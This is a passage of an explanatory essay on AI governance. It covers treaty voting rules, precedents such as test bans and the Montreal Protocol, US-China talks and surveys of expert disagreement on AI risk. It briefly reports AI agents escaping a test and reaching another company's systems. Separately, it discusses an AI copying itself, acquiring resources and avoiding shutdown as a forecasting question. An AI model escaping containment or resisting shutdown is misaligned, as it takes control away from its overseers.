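On ordinary matters, the two-thirds rule is the least burdensome and unanimity is by far the most. But when an unwanted decision could be ruinous, unanimity becomes the least burdensome. Buchanan and Tullock argue that people who could lose their property will put up with a great deal of bargaining to keep a veto, or will prefer that the group make no decision at all. States take the same view of weapons and technologies that their security depends on.

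The next chapter, Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*, argues that if bargaining took no time or effort, everyone should want unanimity, because the group could buy the consent of anyone who stood to lose. For example, neighbours who suffer from a factory's smoke could pay taxes that subsidise the owners' smoke-abatement equipment. If the smoke does more harm than the equipment costs, some payment will satisfy both sides. Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out that dictatorship would be the best rule if only the time and effort of bargaining mattered.

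The model does not explain everything about treaties. A state that is outvoted on a treaty's text can refuse to join, whereas a citizen who is outvoted on a tax still has to pay it, so the state needs a veto less. States still demand one, partly because a treaty can hurt states that stay out by restricting trade with them or making their weapons seem illegitimate. A treaty's supporters often accept the veto because they hope it will keep the major powers in the negotiations.

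### Treaties that had to deal with holdouts

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It took effect in October, once those three had ratified it. France and China refused to join. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. But the three countries that signed in August had produced nearly all the fallout, so the amount of radioactive carbon in the air soon began to decline. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground.

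The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear tests, including underground ones, but it takes effect only after 44 listed states ratify it. The list consists of the states that had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations. Several nuclear powers did not want to be bound unless India, Pakistan and Israel were too. India objected to being on the list and never signed. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, leaving nine of the 44 required ratifications missing, including those of the United States and China. The treaty has still had some effect. In the 25 years after it opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons, and the treaty's monitoring stations detected the North Korean tests. The established nuclear powers might have stopped testing anyway, since they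 had already learned a lot from more than 2,000 explosions.

The Montreal Protocol had a much more practical threshold. It needed eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. The treaty couldn't start without most of the market, but no small country could block it. It took effect on 1 January 1989, less than sixteen months after the signing. Members then had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, which made it costly to stay out. In 1990 they also agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund is close to what Buchanan and Tullock meant by buying consent.

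The protocol also lets a two-thirds vote of its members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the result binds members who voted against it. The 1987 version also required the majority to represent at least half of consumption. Buchanan and Tullock had argued that people might unanimously agree to let later decisions pass without unanimity, because nobody knows who will be in the minority. In practice the members have tightened the limits by consensus, but a lone objector has less to gain from holding out when the others can call a vote.

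In arms control, states usually know in advance whether a treaty would favour them. The Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva, needs consensus even to set its agenda. In August 1996 India blocked it from approving the comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The conference has not produced a treaty since. In 2009 its members agreed on a programme of work that included talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, but Pakistan then kept the talks from starting because it feared being left permanently behind India.

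Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty also turned to the General Assembly. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty under a consensus rule in March 2013. Five days later the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, and it took effect in December 2014 after 50 states had ratified it. The largest arms exporters could still refuse to join. Russia stayed out, and the United States signed but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. It is hard to show that the treaty has reduced sales to governments that misuse the weapons.

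A treaty does not need global consensus, and sometimes works well without it. How well it works depends a great deal on which countries have not joined.

### When one holdout matters

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett explains why a missing country matters more for some problems than for others. Progress on climate change depends on the total effort of all countries. If countries that produce 90 percent of emissions cut them in half, world emissions fall by 45 percent, provided the other countries don't increase theirs. But smallpox eradication depended on the country that was furthest behind. The last natural outbreak was in Somalia in 1977, and until it ended no country could safely stop vaccinating. Barrett also describes problems that a single successful effort can solve, such as deflecting an asteroid. Finding a reliable way to control very capable AI might be partly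 like this. Only one team would have to find it, though every developer would then have to use it.

Many harms from AI depend on how much governments do in total to prevent them. If half the world's governments made it harder to use AI for fraud, there would probably be less fraud, though some criminals would move to other countries. The worst scenarios are more like smallpox, because a system that escaped its developer's control, or a published model that helped amateurs make a pandemic virus, could harm everyone even if it came from only one country.

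A treaty can still reduce the risk if some developers stay outside it. Suppose that five developers could build a dangerous system, and that each has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over the next decade. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. A treaty that stopped four of them would reduce it to 10 percent, which removes about three quarters of the risk. If there were 50 such developers and the treaty stopped 45, the risk would fall from more than 99 percent to about 41 percent, because five would remain outside it.

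The treaty could also make the holdout more dangerous. If the fifth developer hired the others' researchers and took over their customers, and its chance of causing a catastrophe rose from 10 to 41 percent, the treaty would not have reduced the overall risk. A partial treaty is therefore most useful when there are few capable developers and the members can keep the outsiders from catching up.

### Few developers or many

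António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has warned that two countries and a few companies hold most of the power to turn AI into a weapon, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Eric Xu of the Chinese technology company Huawei has suggested that Chinese developers may not be advanced enough to encounter the dangers that US companies report, according to TimesLIVE.

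If this view is right, the United States and China could together cover most of the dangerous development, as three countries covered most nuclear testing in 1963. They and their allies could also deny chips to outsiders, much as the Montreal Protocol's members cut off trade. French President Emmanuel Macron has proposed a similar approach for companies, making access to markets depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. By late 2026, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

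The opposing view is that capabilities spread too quickly for a small group of countries to contain them. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card matched the best models of about a year earlier. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so limits on chips become less effective over time.

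Both views could be right at different times. Probably only a few companies will be able to build the first system with a given dangerous capability, but many more could do so a few years later. A treaty among the leading countries would then gain time, which could be very valuable if they used it to improve defences or learn how to control such systems. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be much harder, because eventually almost every country would have to comply. Not every country would have to agree, since the major powers could impose the ban on some unwilling states by withholding chips, but they could hardly impose it on each other.

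### Broad declarations and narrower duties

The agreements with the most participants have tended to demand the least.

| Agreement | Who joined | Notable absences | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No leading AI power | Cooperation in studying risks; not binding |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Work on identifying severe risks; not binding |
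| Council of Europe convention on AI, opened for signature September 2024 | The EU, UK, US and Japan, among others | China and Russia | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law; binds those that ratify |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | US and UK | Principles for inclusive and sustainable AI; not binding |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | No leading AI power | Voluntary cooperation |

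At the 2023 summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris talked about addressing "threats to humanity as a whole". In Paris, her successor J.D. Vance said that he had not come to talk about AI safety. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) uses this contrast to argue that summits are too entangled in geopolitics to build scientific consensus, and proposes that a leading AI research conference do it instead. The two countries that refused to sign in Paris had different reasons. The United States was worried about excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement did not deal well enough with national security and lacked practical detail on global governance.

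The Council of Europe convention shows that a group of countries can accept binding duties without every country agreeing, but these duties barely address the risk of extinction. The convention takes effect after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Countries can exempt activities that protect national security, and can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or deal with those companies in another way.

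The United Nations has the most members and has mainly produced forums for discussion. All 193 member states adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The majority could therefore create a source of evidence even though the leading AI power objected. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. But the panel cannot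 require governments to act. The General Assembly planned an informal meeting on AI for 15 December 2026 to build support for the next Global Dialogue in May 2027.

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Hinton and Bengio, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", things that AI systems must never do or be used for. As the deadline approached, governments were still at an early stage. At a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risk.

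Governments may all say that AI is risky but mean different things by it. *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, a set of podcast notes published by Goldberg, describes an especially sharp divide between developed and developing countries. Russia took advantage of this divide in November 2026 with a resolution that supports wider access to AI for developing countries and opposes its monopolisation by a few companies and states. A General Assembly committee passed the resolution over Western opposition by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider it in December. Majority voting allowed the committee to pass a text that fewer than half of the participating states supported. But a resolution like this does not bind the states that voted against it, and any limit on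 frontier AI would need several of them to cooperate.

### How a veto weakened the talks on AI weapons

The consensus rule had a more visible effect in Geneva that month, when parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discussed weapons that can select and attack targets without human control. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

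Løvold describes how the text changed over the week. By Thursday evening, states had proposed "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument" instead of "protocol". A protocol would have been a binding addition to the convention. On Friday the draft used the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, it referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying whether the instrument would be binding. Russia still objected. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

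Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, gives a similar account of the result. States agreed to work out a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. More evidence that the weapons are dangerous would probably not have changed this, because the countries resisting a treaty want to be free to develop the weapons.

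Countries that want a ban can negotiate one elsewhere. Campaigners against landmines left the same convention's talks in the 1990s, and a group of states adopted a ban in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but many other countries stopped using landmines and destroyed their stocks. In 2025 five members that border Russia decided to leave because they thought they might need the mines to stop an invasion. A ban on autonomous weapons without the major military powers might likewise establish a norm, but its members would find it hard to comply if they expected to fight an enemy that used such weapons.

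### The United States and China

The US-China talks involve only two governments, but either can still block an agreement. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the talks should also help the two sides share methods for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

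An incident channel is a low-regret measure, because two governments that disagree completely about the risk of extinction would both want to know whether a cyberattack from the other country was an accident. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set up the channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow.

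Bessent said that Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI at the November summit, agreeing that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. The understanding seems broader than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the 2024 understanding appeared in official written statements.

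A deal to slow AI development would be much harder to reach. At the UN Security Council in September, the US representative rejected global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. But China might still not accept a slowdown on American terms. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed pacing AI development that month, the state-backed newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back. The US government tightened its limits on chip exports to China a few days before the Shenzhen summit, which must have strengthened that suspicion.

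Verification is a further obstacle. Countries could detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere from far away, so the 1963 treaty did not require them to trust each other or let in inspectors. It is much harder to tell from abroad whether a human is really making a military decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer could approve every recommendation within seconds and still technically be involved in each decision.

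## What surveys and expert panels show about disagreement on AI risk

In the ozone and lead cases, it mattered a great deal what specialists had agreed on when governments acted. For AI, the best record of what specialists agree on is surveys of researchers. People frequently quote the headline figures, often without noticing that the surveys covered different questions.

### The largest survey of AI researchers

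AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at five leading conferences or in one journal in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 people.

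For the main question about catastrophe, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. A year earlier the median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5 to 10. The mean rose by only about two points.

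The answers vary a great deal. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question about human extinction or permanent loss of control, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. Because the question covers both outcomes, someone who thinks that humanity will probably survive but might permanently lose control of its future could reasonably give a high number.

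Researchers can expect AI to go well and still think the risk is far too high. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent of researchers thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

Survey answers about AI risk depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents about catastrophe caused by AI advances in general, and others about catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. The second is a case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Yet the median was 5 percent for the general question and 10 percent for the narrower one. Respondents seem to have formed their estimates when they read the question, and a specific story probably made catastrophe easier to imagine. The latest survey has a similar inconsistency about timing. Researchers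 gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2098.

The low response rate is a more serious problem. If 51 percent of the tenth who replied put the risk at 10 percent or more, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from about 5 to 95 percent. The true share is very unlikely to be near either extreme, but the results could still be moderately biased. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of the questions took the perspective of people who fear extinction. If many sceptics also declined, the results overstate concern.

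The organisers argue in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust their methods are. In their favour, the 2023 invitation revealed little about the questions, so most people who ignored it were not reacting to the subject. There may be another bias, because researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less at these conferences and are probably under-represented. Its effect on the results is unclear, since the companies employ some of the most worried people in the field and some of the most enthusiastic.

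Surveys of self-selected groups can give very different results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was 50.5 percent on an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. By contrast, researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their concerns, and Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they are not worried about extinction. Portfolio reports that only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in an open question. This doesn't contradict AI Impacts, because a person who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of extinction in the distant future may still worry more about the deepfakes already in circulation.

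### Panels that asked about other catastrophes

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and test predictions, compares specialists with superforecasters, people who have predicted world events unusually accurately. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, 80 specialists in various risks and 89 superforecasters spent months exchanging arguments. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups' forecasts barely converged, even though participants had financial incentives to write persuasive arguments.

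FRI's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks more than 300 specialists about nearer-term developments. In 2025 it asked how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. According to the quartiles in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the panel put the chance at about 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at about 30 percent or less. So these specialists disagree widely about what AI will be able to do, as well as about whether it will be dangerous. Forecasters can learn from their errors on the mathematics question whichever way it resolves, which isn't true of a question about extinction.

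*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, involved 272 experts from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 20 percent took part. Other participants nominated themselves or came through professional networks.

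Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. On average, the experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. This category covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception, weapons design or copying themselves. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under the same conditions.

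The Delphi study set a much lower threshold for catastrophe than FRI's tournament did, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, though the Delphi study's sound much more alarming. It defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (about a tenth of 1 percent of the world's annual output), or comparable damage to something like democracy. In FRI's tournament, a catastrophe had to kill more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

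| Survey | Respondents | Harm | Period | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%; mean 18.3% |
| FRI tournament, 2022 | AI specialists and superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Medians 3% and 0.38% |
| FRI tournament, 2022 | AI specialists and superforecasters | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Medians 12% and 2.1% |
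| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Experts on each of 24 AI risks | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | By 2030 | Means above 5% for every risk; highest 21.5% |

The period a risk estimate covers matters as much as the harm it describes. If the danger is the same every year, a 10 percent chance over five years implies a 79 percent chance over 75 years, and a 10 percent chance over 75 years implies only a 0.7 percent chance over the next five. So if two experts have different periods in mind, they can disagree greatly while both saying "10 percent", or agree while giving very different numbers.

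The Delphi study also shows how an average can conceal disagreement. The 95 percent confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, describes the precision of the panel's average, not the spread of the experts' answers. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the extremes of severity. The typical expert expected "substantial" harm from most risks, but some thought catastrophe much more likely than others did. The experts also disagreed more about risks without historical precedents, such as AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend, than about risks such as cybercrime.

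Specialists disagree most, and have the least evidence, about the worst outcomes from AI. This is a problem for policy because the expected loss depends heavily on those outcomes.

### Whether sceptics simply know less

One explanation for the disagreement is that sceptics haven't studied the arguments. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people, mostly academics. Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates a response rate of 10 percent. Respondents were asked how strongly they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew certain technical terms, but not for probabilities.

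Among respondents, 77 percent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43 percent agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. These views are consistent, since someone can think a risk deserves attention and still think that other people exaggerate it. But campaigners and sceptics could give opposite impressions of the survey by each quoting only the result that suits them.

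Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People in one see future AI as a controllable tool and tend to believe that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People in the other see it as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. Only 21 percent of respondents had a fair knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Those who knew such terms were less likely to hold the tool view. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

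Field suggests that some scepticism comes from ignorance of the research, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. It may also arise partly because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Only about a tenth of the respondents worked on AI safety, and most of those came from one fellowship programme. Field also gave respondents a short article to read, usually about the dangers of AI or other technologies, and found no clear effect on their opinions.

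### An adversarial collaboration

FRI tested the explanation more thoroughly in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, debated, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. By the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median sceptic at 0.12 percent.

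The sceptics and the concerned participants still disagreed after eight weeks of study, so ignorance cannot explain much of their disagreement. Both groups thought very powerful AI was likely to arrive by 2100, but they differed more about what would follow. The sceptics tended to expect slower change, with time for people to notice problems and correct them. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned participants a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in that period.

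The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point on average. Ordinary evidence can't close so large a gap, because moving someone from 0.12 to 20 percent would take an observation about 200 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not.

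Twenty-two people cannot represent a whole field, and FRI chose them because they disagreed. Still, the result suggests that a few more years of research may not produce consensus, and that governments will have to make most of their important AI decisions this decade while well-informed people disagree about the risk by a factor of 100 or more.

### Disputes about causes, forecasts and values

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in 2025), an analysis of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, supports part of this picture. The researchers used language models to extract guests' conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and to classify the premises as facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or value judgements. They then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the pair settled everything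 else.

The study compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk and judged that 82 percent had incompatible conclusions. Causal claims made up 40 percent of the root disagreements, forecasts 26 percent, and value judgements only 11 percent. Facts about the present made up 19 percent of the root disagreements, although they were 39 percent of the premises.

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers catastrophe almost certain, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will become dangerous and whether people could recover from a mistake. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with many well-behaved AI systems defending people against the bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves and thinks nobody would get a second chance after a failure.

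The small share of value disputes partly reflects the topic. Almost nobody favours extinction, so people who argue about whether it will happen disagree about causes and forecasts. If the podcast guests had discussed whether to pause AI development, they would also have had to say how much risk they would accept in exchange for new medicines, and whether governments should be allowed to restrict companies on uncertain evidence. Values mattered more in the study's comparison of arguments about AI companions, where people disagreed about what a good relationship is, but that sample was too small for firm conclusions.

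Other reasons for caution are that podcast guests are not a sample of specialists, and that three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, but this tests whether the models summarised people faithfully more than whether they found the real source of each dispute. Koçak and colleagues cite FRI's collaboration as support, since it also attributed the disagreement mainly to causal models and forecasts. Because the two studies used such different methods, their agreement is some evidence for this explanation.

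If they are right, better evidence could in principle narrow the dispute. But if-then commitments may help less than their supporters hope, because more of the disputes seem to be about how dangerous a capability would be than about whether it will appear.

### What experts recommend

Surveys that ask about measures find much more agreement. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. Of the 92 people they invited from those companies, universities and civil society, 51 replied. On average, respondents agreed with each of the 50 practices listed. For several practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by outsiders, 98 percent agreed.

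That survey is now mainly of historical interest, since some companies have adopted versions of these practices. In December 2024, Risto Uuk and colleagues published a more detailed study, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, in which 76 experts judged 27 measures against four types of risk, such as attacks on critical infrastructure and damage to democratic processes. Three measures did best: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. More than 60 percent of the experts agreed that each would be effective against all four types of risk, and more than 40 percent included each in their preferred combination of measures.

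A less formal agreement, and a clear example of an incompletely theorised one, came from two groups known for disagreeing. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence arrives within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. Late that year members of both groups wrote a joint article. They still disagreed about how soon very powerful AI would arrive, but they agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that such systems should not control critical infrastructure. They also supported transparency, audits, reporting and better government tracking of what AI companies are doing.

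A smaller Delphi study in 2026 was less encouraging. Its 24 experts considered possible US policies and found few viable. This doesn't necessarily contradict Uuk and colleagues, whose experts judged whether measures would be effective and technically feasible, because a measure could be both and still have no realistic chance in Congress.

Researchers also disagree about whether to slow AI development. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34 percent of researchers said a faster global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a slower pace, and 29 percent chose the current one, Portfolio reports. Yet 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety. In October 2026, after a summer of AI incidents, nearly 40 percent of 103 researchers surveyed by the news site Cybernews wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according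 to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. That sample is too small, and too different from the earlier one, to show that opinion has changed.

One survey came close to asking about the action threshold directly. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that most of the national security professionals who responded thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. Respondents could agree on this without agreeing on either the risk or the tolerable level. The question is useful, but the survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, and the answer doesn't show that any particular restriction would reduce the risk.

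### The International AI Safety Report

Surveys count opinions but rarely explain them well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is meant to explain them rather than count them. Governments commissioned the first edition after the 2023 summit at Bletchley. More than 100 independent experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, wrote the 2026 edition, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and several international organisations.

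The experts did not have to agree on how likely each danger is. Where specialists disagree, the text describes the competing views and the evidence for them. For example, it states that current AI systems lack the capabilities that would cause people to lose control of them, and that experts differ greatly about how likely such a loss of control is in future. The experts did not vote, average their estimates or recommend particular policies. Robert Watson wanted scientists to handle disagreement in the ozone assessment in a similar way. Both approaches have the advantage that a government that distrusts the most alarmed researchers, or the least, can see that the writers also took the opposing view seriously.

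The disadvantage of the panel's report is that phrases such as "some experts" do not show whether 5% or half of the field holds a view. The writers also have to decide which views to include, and their chair is a prominent advocate of precaution. Readers need surveys to judge how common a view is and panel reports to judge whether it is well founded.

The report is also the best-known source of the term "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can advance quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to interpret. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, serious harm may occur before they are prepared.

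The term is a useful reminder that waiting is a decision with its own risks, but "dilemma" suggests that there are only two options. The 2025 edition mentioned two ways to ease the problem. One is rules that trigger protections when new evidence of danger appears, which are if-then commitments. The other is requirements that developers provide evidence of safety before they release a model, which move the burden of proof to the developer. Both make it more likely that someone will collect the evidence, but they don't settle how much is enough.

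### Whether the agreement on measures is real

Sceptics have good reason to ask who answered the surveys of measures. Schuett and colleagues chose the 92 people they invited, many of whom already worked on AI governance. If a critic of regulation had drawn up the list, the results might have been quite different. But non-response can't explain the majority for audits among the people invited. If 50 of the 51 respondents supported audits and all 41 people who did not reply opposed them, 54 percent of those invited would still have been in favour. In a survey with a 10 percent response rate, the people who did not reply could outweigh even unanimous support among those who did.

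The joint article from the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams avoids part of this problem because its writers come from opposing camps. But they were a handful of people who wanted to find common ground, and neither camp includes those who think almost any AI regulation does more harm than good.

Vague wording is a bigger weakness. "Third-party audits" might mean that a company pays a consultant to read its documents, or that a government inspector gets full access to a model and can stop its release. Experts who favour either version can agree with the same statement. This problem is especially severe in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which asked experts how much the risks would fall if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", without specifying any. The estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 percent,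 but each expert may have imagined a different set of policies, so the result does not support any one of them. Because the efforts are cost-effective by definition, they are also hard to oppose.

The team kept the description brief because it feared that specific figures would anchor the answers. It also acknowledges that it did not ask which measures would work, which ones governments should adopt or what they would cost. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, on the project's website, is less careful and states that experts "point to three implications", including stronger controls and rules with enforcement. Some participants did argue for regulation in their comments, but the panel never voted on those implications. The panel did agree on who should act. For most of the risks, it assigned developers of general-purpose AI a high degree of responsibility for addressing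 them, and it rated the responsibility of governments, regulators and standards bodies just as highly.

Most of these surveys also left out the drawbacks of the policies. Almost anyone who worries about AI at all can agree that a company should assess risks before a release, if the assessment has no drawbacks. The same person might object if the assessment delayed a useful medical system by a year or if only the largest companies could afford it. Respondents probably split evenly on the pace of development because they thought about what they would have to give up.

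Cost does not explain all the agreement, because some of the measures, such as reporting incidents and testing for dangerous capabilities, would be worth taking even if the risks turned out to be small. The same few measures also appear in surveys with different samples and in a text by people who publicly disagree. Many specialists therefore probably agree on finding out more about advanced AI systems and letting outsiders check them. The surveys do not show agreement on what should happen when a check finds something alarming.

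Researchers could design a better survey by describing one audit regime in detail, including who carries it out and whether it can block a release, and then asking each expert the longest delay they would accept, from a week to a year. Saeri and colleagues propose something similar, a Delphi study of how effective and practical individual measures are. If experts who put the risk at 1 percent and experts who put it at 20 percent both accepted a month's delay, a legislator would learn more from that than from another median estimate of the probability of extinction.

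## What AI policy was adopted from 2023 to 2026 despite disagreement

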